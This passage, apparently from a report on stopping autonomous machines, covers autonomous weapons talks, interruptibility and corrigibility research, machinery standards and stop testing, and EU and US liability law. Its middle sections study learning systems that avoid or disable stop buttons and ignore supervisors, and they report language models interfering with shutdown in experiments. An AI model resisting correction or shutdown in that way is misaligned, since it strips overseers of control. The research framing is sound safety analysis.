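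In a current of 1 m/s, a loose naval mine drifts 3.6 km during the hour that the 1907 treaty allows. A drone flying at 25 m/s covers that distance in less than two and a half minutes, and 90 km in an hour.

Amended Protocol II lets an army lay longer-lasting anti-personnel mines by hand if it fences, marks and guards the area. The fence and markings warn people about the mines, but a fence can't warn people about a drone that comes to them.

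**Failure during the search.** If 10% of 10,000 small electric drones failed to end their search on time, 1,000 would still be in the air looking for targets. They couldn't keep searching for 30 days, because they would have to come down when their batteries ran out, so a backup that took effect weeks later would be useless.

Unlike a mine, which self-destructs where it lies, a drone may reach its time limit above a school, so it needs a safe place to land as well as a timer. Once the drone has landed, its warhead poses much the same danger as a mine, so the limits on mines become a reasonable model for it.

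### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes Amended Protocol II. The treaty has 128 member states, and its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted the elements of a possible agreement.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, included most of the limits that can substitute for the ability to stop a weapon. It said that states should limit the types of targets a weapon can attack, how long and where it can operate, and how many attacks it can carry out by itself. It also said that the weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and that its users should restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter.

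The draft also asked states to ensure that people can deactivate such weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons have self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. The "or" allows a weapon that nobody can deactivate, provided it has one of these mechanisms. If the text required both, a weapon without a link would comply only if its timer counted as timely deactivation. The clause also sets no maximum failure rate or deadline for the mechanisms, whereas the mine protocol sets both. A mechanism that failed in a third of weapons, or took a week to act, could fit the wording.

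On 1 September 2026, a Human Rights Watch statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), still listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the contents of draft paragraph 36. Two days later, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a revision from which he had removed a paragraph against making or transferring weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), some delegations wouldn't accept "shall" in that paragraph, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

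The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version left out ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. Omitting design matters particularly for self-neutralisation, because a commander can shorten a weapon's search before launch but can't add a mechanism that the manufacturer left out.

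Human Rights Watch doesn't list deactivation among the cuts, which is weak evidence that it stayed in the text. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), by a Korean campaigner who attended, reports that negotiators in closed meetings deleted or weakened many of the specific provisions on human control. It is unclear from these accounts whether the final report contains the "and/or" clause. The only safe source for the clause is the report itself, which the UN's disarmament office lists among the meeting's documents (UNODA, 2026).

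Negotiators also argued over word order. The draft phrase "human judgment and control" became "control and human judgment", which the United States, Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea favoured. Egypt objected that a state could then claim to comply by fitting a safety device. The concern is reasonable, because a self-destruct timer provides control without any judgement after launch. Ireland and Norway secured an additional sentence requiring people to judge which measures the law requires and to carry them out, however they exercise control. On that reading, a timer would be enough only if someone had good reason to believe it was sufficient.

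The definition of these weapons may prove more useful. According to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair said on 4 September that whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He added that a weapon still counts if people set a category of targets and the system chooses within it. The Zaporizhzhia drone would therefore count if investigators have described its software correctly.

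At a review conference from 16 to 20 November, governments had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the states agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

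The United States prefers something closer to guidelines. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reports that Washington considers the existing laws of war sufficient, a position Russia, India and Turkey support. In a September meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its form. Under that approach, one army could require a working abort command while another relied on a timer, and both could say they had kept control.

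Many states support a treaty, but there is no consensus on one. Around 100 states backed binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. Austria argued before the conference that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate wouldn't resolve the remaining disputes.

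The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the November outcome. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. The ban on targeting people would cover drones like those in the Bakhmut test, if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate. It might not cover a drone trained to attack propane tanks. The restrictions on area and target type would matter more for such a drone.

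Any such rule would be difficult to enforce. Hindustan Times points out that a drone that follows an operator's choice can look the same from outside as one that makes its own, so the evidence may have to come from wreckage. A self-destruct charge would often destroy that evidence, while self-neutralisation could leave the computer intact for investigators. But an army that worries about the enemy copying its software has a reason to prefer the charge.

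In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the talks failed, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Governments that thought Amended Protocol II too weak did this in 1997, when they went outside the convention to agree a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could set deadlines and failure rates without waiting for consensus. But Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, and several European countries have recently withdrawn from it because of the threat from Russia.

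## Machines whose training affects how they respond to being stopped

A robot that follows a fixed program behaves the same way however often people stop it. A welding arm that has been stopped 500 times repeats the same path on its next run, because pressing the stop button doesn't change the program. Stops can change the behaviour of a machine that learns from experience. If its training rewards finished tasks, a stop that keeps it from finishing lowers its score, so it can learn to act in ways that make stops less likely, even without any wish to survive.

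### The robot that learned to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is more important. But it rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and then a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward.

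If we ignore the time needed to go out, interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the outside boxes most. If it could also disable its stop button, it would have an incentive to do so, because each trip would earn 1 again. Deleting the interrupted trips from the training data doesn't reliably fix the problem, since that can introduce another bias.

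A learning system is safely interruptible if people can interrupt it repeatedly and it still learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. If the warehouse robot were safely interruptible, it would keep going out for boxes even though somebody fetched it whenever it rained. Orseau and Armstrong treat a stop as a temporary replacement of the robot's chosen action rather than as an event in its surroundings. Whether stops then affect what the robot learns depends on its learning rule.

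Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard rules. Both keep a table of estimates, *Q*, of the reward that follows from each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the latest action towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** *r* + *γ* × the highest *Q* among the actions available next
- **Sarsa:** *r* + *γ* × the *Q* of the action the robot actually takes next

Here *r* is the reward just received and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Going outside earns no reward by itself, so its estimated value depends on what comes next. With *γ* close to 1, Q-learning estimates it at about 1, the value of carrying a box, even if someone then forces a shutdown. Sarsa's estimate is about 0.5, because half of its updates use the forced shutdown. The programmer can fix Sarsa by making it update with an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the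 forced one.

Q-learning is unaffected by the stop only if the software records it as a change of action. If the software instead records that the robot chose to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning also lowers its estimate to 0.5.

The mathematical guarantee requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so some presses of the button must have no effect during training. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance that a press fails can be as high as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. This limit is 10% after 100 visits and 1% after 10,000. ISO requires an emergency stop to work at all times, so such a schedule is acceptable only in simulation, or for a routine pause command on a robot that also has a separate emergency stop.

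*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms, and only in the limit of long training. A robot partway through training may still avoid stops. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly, can easily be given the property. Engineers train many walking robots with such methods.

Ignoring stops in training also has disadvantages. If somebody stops a robot just before it hits a shelf, the robot learns nothing from the stop, so the reward has to penalise the collision. The robot also doesn't prepare for stops it could expect. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an interruption every night at 2 am, before which a robot should put its load down. They think scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

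### The off-switch game

A robot can also be designed to treat a stop as evidence about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is designed to benefit a person but is uncertain how much an action would benefit her. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

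In this example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

- Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect supervisor is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it would do harm.

The robot's incentive to defer is the difference between 6 and 2. If the supervisor makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth

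0.6(1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4*e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

This falls to 2 when *e* = 0.4. If she is wrong more often than that, the robot's calculation favours acting without asking.

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the fewer human mistakes it takes to remove its incentive to defer. With the same stakes, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is above one half, the incentive ends when the human's error rate *e* reaches 1 − *p*.

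| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a perfect supervisor | Error rate at which the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot should sometimes disregard a person who tries to switch it off. Their example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. A robot that follows this reasoning has to judge who is competent to stop it, whereas a factory emergency stop works for anyone who presses it.

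A less certain robot has a stronger incentive to defer, but it is also less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, since a very uncertain robot would keep asking for permission.

### Mistaken supervisors and mistaken robots

Even a small rate of supervisor error can remove a machine's incentive to defer. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for a customer. The assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable customer is worth 40.5. The assistant therefore has no incentive to defer if her answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. They might be misleading because she lies or because the assistant mishears her.

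One reply is that a machine should ignore an unreliable supervisor. Neth accepts that this can be rational if the machine's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the approach was meant to spare engineers from specifying exactly what people want, and specifying the right initial beliefs is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that failures to defer might be rare. Neth answers that a single failure could do irreversible harm, and that there is no good reason to assume failures would be rare.

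Neth also objects that some machines might not value the information a supervisor provides. Under some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, a machine can rationally avoid information because it might be misleading. Designers may want a robot that works near people to give the worst outcomes extra weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game, the supervisor is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

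The most serious objection to a stop button is that the robot's beliefs may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which there is a 10% chance that a programming error reverses a sign, so that the robot counts a large loss as a large gain. A robot with this error goes ahead whatever anyone tells it, because no order can make the action look bad in its calculation. The possible loss is so large that even a 10% chance of it makes the average result negative under any instructions.

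People most need a stop button when a machine is malfunctioning, but here the incentive to obey depends on the part that has malfunctioned. If Carey's robot has to obey a shutdown command whatever it calculates, the average result can be positive again, but it turns negative once the robot can take a route that avoids the place where the command works.

*Human Control* (2023) offers a partial reply by proving that this kind of robot obeys under certain conditions. These include a person who never requests an unnecessary shutdown and a robot that knows everything the person has observed. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. However, they exclude much of what makes a supervisor useful. For example, if she stops a robot because she smells burning and it has no smoke sensor, the second condition isn't met.

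### Removing the reason to resist

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted a machine that never has a reason to resist. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible machine with a shutdown button should:

1. shut down when someone presses the button
2. not try to prevent the press
3. not try to cause the press
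4. make sure that any machines it creates also obey shutdown commands
5. otherwise do its job.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. If the machine gets less reward for shutting down than for carrying on, it has an incentive to keep the button from shutting it down. If it gets more reward for shutting down, it has an incentive to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

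A technique called utility indifference adjusts the rewards so that a machine expects the same total whether or not it is stopped. In simple cases, this removes the machine's incentives to prevent or cause a stop, but it doesn't ensure that systems the machine creates can also be stopped. In one example, a machine that writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery wouldn't give up even the slightest reward to make that machinery obey a stop command.

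The version that Soares and colleagues analysed can also favour pressing the stop button after bad luck. Suppose the machine gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. If the machine builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, every run without a press ends in heads and is worth 10. The adjustment values a stopped run the same as an unstopped one, so the calculated average rises to 10, even though the chance of heads has not changed.

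Soares and colleagues found no method that met all five requirements. *The Shutdown Problem*, a later working paper, proves three theorems suggesting that machines that meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the same five requirements.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the problem so that the right behaviour depends on the circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because a machine whose actions would lead to catastrophe should perhaps encourage one. This version suits physical machines better. Soares and colleagues asked whether a machine should immediately stop controlling heavy equipment if that could endanger people nearby, which is the problem of choosing a safe state.

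### How far this reaches robots now in use

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports resistance in 3 of 10 trials on a physical robot dog.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced one model's resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to complete its main task. The resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority. This supports the view that a model can resist shutdown without wanting to survive, but instructions aren't a dependable safeguard. Schlatter and colleagues found that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The models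 they name date from 2025, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

The robot dog was a demonstration, and none of these findings shows a robot in ordinary use resisting its stop button. A robot can learn to avoid stops only if its training includes runs in which people stopped it, being stopped lowers its score, and it can do something that makes stops rarer. The welding arm doesn't learn. Many robots with learned vision or balance finish their training before delivery and then run fixed software, so they don't learn from being stopped at work.

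A robot can learn to avoid being stopped if the manufacturer trains the next version on records from robots at work. In an invented example, a delivery robot can complete three trips an hour on a busy street, but people stop 30% of them, leaving 2.1 deliveries an hour. A quiet route takes longer but has no stops, and allows 2.4. Training on deliveries per hour would favour the quiet route, even if people had good reasons for stopping the robot. To the company, this would look like an ordinary improvement in route planning.

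Training can also make a robot harder to stop without teaching it anything about stops. The Unitree humanoid that thrashed after its fall in February may be an example, if Eren Chen's unconfirmed explanation is right.

### Wiring the stop outside the learned controller

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by keeping the stop out of the learned controller. A factory arm's hard-wired power cut and spring brakes don't depend on the controller, so they work whatever it has learned. Carey argues for a similar approach in software, using a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the program contains large errors. Runtime monitors also need to be separate from the learned controller.

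For a fenced arm that is safe without power, keeping the stop function separate from the learned software is better than trying to give the controller the right incentives. The software must not be able to change the size of a scanner's protective zone or reset the safety controller after a stop, because either could undo the protection without interfering with the stop button.

A drone in flight or a standing humanoid robot needs a controller to keep it airborne or upright until it reaches a safe state. If the learned controller does this, stopping safely depends on it. A separate fixed controller avoids this dependence, but it is much harder to verify than a switch that disconnects a motor.

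Distance is another limit, since a wired stop can't work on a drone 5 km away. The drone's radio receiver and watchdog timer can still be separate from the learned controller, so that the drone can't avoid a stop by flying out of range, because the timer stops it when the signal is lost. On a weapon launched without a link, the timer that ends the search also needs to be separate from the learned controller.

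Even when the stop button is wired separately, a supervisor who sees only what the learned controller reports may not notice that a stop is needed. A delivery robot on a quiet route may have a working button but seldom pass anyone who could press it. Stops also still enter the training data, so a robot that goes on learning needs a training method that keeps them from lowering the value it assigns to the interrupted task.

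## Testing the stop and the laws that require one

Engineers can estimate how often a stop will fail if they keep it separate from the learned controller. Switches, relays and brakes wear out in familiar ways, and two standards give methods for calculating a rating from data about these parts.

### How engineers rate a stop function

The performance levels a to e come from ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related controls of machinery. IEC 61508, a broader standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. Both scales apply to a single function, such as stopping the arm when the gate opens, and not to the robot as a whole.

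Both count dangerous failures, meaning those that would keep the function from working when somebody needs it. A fault that halts the robot unnecessarily isn't dangerous in this sense. The last column of the table assumes five million robots that each have one such function and run for 4,000 hours a year, or 20 billion hours a year in total.

| Performance level | Matching SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Failures a year in 5 million robots |
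|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10 to 100 | 200,000 to 2 million |
| b | 1 | 3 to 10 | 60,000 to 200,000 |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 | 20,000 to 60,000 |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 200 to 2,000 |

For a function needed less than once a year, IEC 61508 limits the chance that it fails when called on. For SIL 2, that chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

To find the level a machine needs, the designer considers how badly it could hurt someone, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. The designer then has to show that the stop function reaches that level. Wen and Tan (2026), in *An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System*, a master's thesis supported by Volvo Group, did this for a prototype meant for driverless vehicles in places such as ports and mines. Four things determined the result:

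- **Architecture.** Two processors read the button separately and check each other, so one fault shouldn't disable the stop.
- **Reliability.** The calculation gave each processor a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years, the most the standard allows a designer to claim here.
- **Self-checks.** These should detect 96% of dangerous failures in one processor and 93% in the other.
- **Common causes.** The design scored 80 points for measures against faults that hit both processors. The standard requires 65.

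One failure in 100 years is about 1.1 per million hours, slightly above the limit for level d. The second processor and the self-checks compensate for this, and Wen and Tan conclude that the design reaches level d.

That conclusion is limited because the common-cause score adds up points for precautions and doesn't measure how often both processors fail together. The processors share a chip, so damage to it could affect both. The prototype also switches lamps instead of brakes. On a real vehicle, a worn brake could make the stop fail even if both processors worked.

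### Why thousands of failures would injure few people

At level d, the five million robots would have 2,000 to 20,000 dangerous failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if someone needs the stop before the fault is found.

Suppose robots' stops fail 20,000 times, each robot runs 16 hours a day for 250 days a year, and somebody needs its stop once every 1,000 running hours on average. If staff test the stop every morning, a fault stays hidden for about 8 running hours on average. Somebody has about a 0.8% chance of needing the stop in that time, so in about 160 of the failures somebody needs the stop while it is broken. If staff test it only once a year, that happens in about 15,000 of them.

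Even then, the person is in danger only if they are in the robot's path. If that happens in one case out of ten, daily testing leaves about 16 people in danger and yearly testing about 1,500. These figures are invented, but they show why a cheap daily test can matter more than a better component.

A light curtain needs frequent automatic self-checks. If workers walk through it ten times an hour, one of them will probably do so within minutes of a hidden fault developing, long before the next morning's test could find it.

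### A test programme

A rating describes the design, so somebody also has to test the installed machine. OSHA advises the integrator to carry out an acceptance test on site and the employer to verify it before the first start-up. It also cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during assembly, installation and testing. Everyone should therefore stay out of the robot's reach during the tests, and testers should use dummies in place of people.

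A full programme could run in this order:

1. Press every emergency stop, including those on handheld controllers, and open every gate. Check that each one also halts the conveyors and neighbouring machines it is supposed to halt.
2. Cut the electricity, the compressed air and the control signal, first separately and then together, while the robot is carrying a load. Look for anything that falls, drifts or keeps moving.
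3. Inject faults. Disconnect one of two duplicate wires, freeze the controller, and make a sensor repeat its last reading.
4. Measure the stopping distance at full speed with the heaviest load, and again with hot brakes. Use the longest result when positioning fences and scanners.
5. Rehearse with the real supervisors, at their usual posts and with their usual number of machines. Don't tell them when the fault will come. Time them from the first visible sign of trouble.
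6. Test the restart. Check that a reset alone doesn't start the machine. Put a dummy wherever the person at the controls can't see, and check what prevents the machine from starting.
7. Repeat the tests after each software update, after any change to the tool or layout, and at regular intervals.

ISO 13849 makes the third step, testing under fault conditions, compulsory for designs that depend on duplicate channels or regular self-tests. Wen and Tan planned to unplug wires by hand and to trigger internal faults through a test connection, which avoids damaging the hardware.

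For the seventh step, OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the robot's safety settings. If somebody has shortened a protective zone, the code changes. The comparison is quick, but it can't detect worn brakes or a new shelf that blocks a scanner. A company that updates its robots every week will also want a shorter test, which is reasonable if the stop runs on separate hardware that the update can't alter and if staff still measure a few stops to confirm this.

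### What passing the tests proves

Suppose a stop fails with probability *p* each time. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If all *n* trials succeed, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

*p* < 3/*n*

After 300 successful trials of the stop, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If one of the 300 trials had failed, the rate could be as high as about 1.6%, even if an engineer had found and explained the fault. It is fair to restart the count from zero for the next 300 trials only if the engineer has also fixed the fault.

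Testing alone can rarely confirm level d. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours requires three million hours of operation without one, which is a year's work for 750 robots. Testers would also have to check each robot's stop often enough to find hidden faults. Manufacturers therefore calculate the failure rate from component data and use tests to look for mistakes in the calculations.

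The trials also have to be independent. Pressing one button 300 times in an afternoon is little evidence that the stop will work in cold weather, with worn brakes or on the next robot off the production line. If every robot has a software error that the test conditions don't trigger, testing more robots under those conditions won't find it.

Rehearsals with supervisors provide even less evidence because they take so long, though holding some is better than holding none. A team that responds correctly in 20 unannounced rehearsals could still miss about 14% of real faults, which would make it far less reliable than the electronics.

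### What the ratings miss

A performance level deals mainly with random failures, such as a relay that sticks. ISO 13849 separates these from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, design or software and recur under the same conditions. Component data can't predict systematic failures, so the standard relies on careful design and checking to prevent them.

This is a serious limitation for a robot that detects people with a trained camera system. Suppose people enter its zone ten times an hour and the system misses one person in 100,000. It would then miss someone about once every 10,000 hours, or 100 times per million hours. Even if the circuit that carries out the stop reaches level d, these misses would be at least 100 times as frequent as the failures that level allows. To confirm a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, a tester would need 300,000 independent detections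 without a miss, and repeated recordings of the same ten workers wouldn't be independent.

A robot's surroundings also change after the test. A warehouse may issue new reflective jackets or move a rack, and the camera may then miss people it used to detect. The calculated rating stays the same because no component has failed.

Critics think this leaves workers exposed. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a colleague. The driver brakes in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The article calls for proof that such systems work in real conditions and that their failures can be traced. A European document on the machinery law, published by the Austrian Parliament, also questioned whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks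 of machine learning before they sell a product.

Safety engineers reply that a stop shouldn't depend on such software. Wen and Tan accept that advanced perception can avoid most collisions, but think it may be unreliable as a last defence if it is part of the normal control system.

The engineers' answer works when a simple device, such as a bumper or a laser scanner, can detect the danger, but it doesn't resolve the critics' objection when only the trained camera can detect a person. A company that advertises such a machine as a "level d robot" is applying the circuit's rating to the camera, which the rating doesn't cover.

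### European machinery law

The EU's new machinery regulation, 2023/1230, will apply from 20 January 2027, according to the explainer *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. A Northern Ireland Assembly document gives the same date. The Cypriot news report *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, from Politis, gives 14 January, which appears to be out of date.

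The regulation covers machines that reach the market from that date. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian article on robot lawnmowers, points out that owners can keep using their current mowers. Most robots now in factories will likewise stay under the rules that applied when they reached the market.

The regulation's list of safety requirements has its own section on stopping. Most machines need an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, and it must end the danger as fast as possible without creating new risks. The European Union also sets requirements for what happens before and after a stop:

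- Workers must be able to disconnect every energy source, and to lock the switches if reconnection could endanger someone.
- Stored energy must have a safe way to drain. Some circuits may stay live, for example to hold a part, if the maker takes special steps to protect the operator.
- An unsupervised machine must give a sound or light signal if a fault could endanger people.
- The instructions must explain what to do after an accident, how to clear a likely blockage safely, and how to free a person immediately and gently.

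The instructions on freeing people could have helped in Dundee, where Ronald Adams's colleagues had to call an electrician to lift the arm off him. Such instructions are useful in an emergency only if staff have practised them.

Machines that learn face stricter rules. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that they must stay within defined limits however their behaviour changes. Makers usually declare compliance themselves, but if machine learning with evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside assessor called a notified body must examine the machine.

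Gowling WLG reads this as covering any machine learning used for safety. However, the words "self-evolving behaviour" may not cover a camera system that finished its training before delivery and no longer changes. If the narrower reading is correct, some trained detectors could reach factories without an outside check, even though they can miss people just as easily as detectors that keep learning.

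Technical standards are also late. IBF Solutions' *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), which record an expert group's discussions in April, describe the first official list of standards under the regulation as still to come. For some other dangerous machines, the maker can avoid an outside assessment only by fully applying such standards. In January, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked for a delay to the cybersecurity requirements because manufacturers would have too little time to meet them. The complaint about timing is fair, but a delay would postpone protection against tampering with a robot's stop.

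### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that only cut the power to a standing humanoid robot would be a poor way to comply, because the robot could fall.

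The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

The amendment also took machinery off the list of products to which these rules apply directly. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment were already excluded from the list, so Article 14 will directly govern very few of the robots in factories or on roads. It will still cover some other robots, including many surgical ones, because medical devices remain on the list. The Act excludes AI systems made or used exclusively for military purposes, so weapons depend on separate rules.

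The Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, makers can show that they comply by following standards written for the AI Act. Social Europe calls this a two-year limbo and argues that a standard can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP stresses that the basic safety requirements still apply, but accepts that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

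The duty to fit an emergency stop doesn't depend on the AI Act, so the legal gap is limited to detailed rules on matters such as training data and oversight. The machinery regulation already requires machines with evolving behaviour to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. But these records are meant to let authorities check compliance, so a worker who wants to know why a forklift failed to brake may never see them.

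The amendment's definition of a safety component includes AI meant to prevent injuries and leaves out AI meant only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. Social Europe warns that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking. The present text seems clearly to include emergency braking, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that AI also counts if its failure could endanger people. Borderline cases are more likely to involve software such as a route planner, which is sold for efficiency but also determines how often a robot meets people.

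### American workplace rules

In the United States, OSHA has no regulation specifically for robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards and specific duties to guard machines and control hazardous energy. The lockout procedure comes from the energy rule, 29 CFR 1910.147.

Most of the detail on robot stops comes from industry standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. OSHA therefore suggests that employers write compliance into their contracts with integrators and verify it on delivery. The integrator should complete a risk assessment before the robot goes into service and give the employer the results. Afterwards, the employer is responsible for keeping the installation compliant.

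This gives companies more freedom than the European system, but it leaves more of the checking to the buyer. A small factory buying its first robot may not know what to put in the contract. Driverless cars on public roads have their own rules, such as California's permit conditions and the UN driving regulation.

### Who answers when a stop fails

| Party | Main duties | Example of a failure it may have to answer for |
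|---|---|---|
| Maker | Safe design, instructions and warnings | An update disables the stop |
| Integrator | Risk assessment and layout of the installation | The scanner is too close to the arm |
| Company operating the robot | Maintenance, training and regular tests | Nobody has checked the brakes, or a manager lets staff bypass a gate switch |
| Supervisor | Attention and following procedures | The supervisor watches television instead of the machine |

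One company can have several of these roles. In the United States, an employer that installs its own robots should also meet the integrator's requirements. According to Politis, in the EU anyone who substantially modifies a machine, by changing its use or how dangerous it is, counts as its maker and must repeat the safety approval.

Following a published standard may not be enough to avoid liability. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers of AI-equipped machines to take account of the current state of science and technology while they wait for official standards. For example, a maker that knows its camera misses kneeling people would be unwise to rely on a standard that doesn't cover that case.

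The death of Robert Williams at Ford's Michigan plant led to an early civil verdict. In 1983 a jury ordered Litton Industries, which made the machine, to pay his family $10 million. The family had argued that the machine lacked safety measures, such as a warning sound as it approached. American workers usually can't sue their employer for ordinary negligence, because workers' compensation takes the place of a lawsuit. Families therefore often sue the maker or integrator, even when the employer's procedures were also poor.

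New European product-liability rules will treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. This should make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by a bad update, although showing that a trained detector was defective may still require expert evidence and access to the maker's data.

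The supervisor can also face criminal charges. The operator of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In 2019, prosecutors had found no basis for charging Uber itself. The company had settled with members of the victim's family in 2018.

Holding the operator responsible was reasonable, but she was the only one who got a criminal record, even though the safety board had also blamed Uber. Social Europe argues that the people who design, make and deploy a machine should be held responsible. Records of unannounced rehearsals would help a court apply that principle, because they would show whether a company knew that its supervisors couldn't respond in time.
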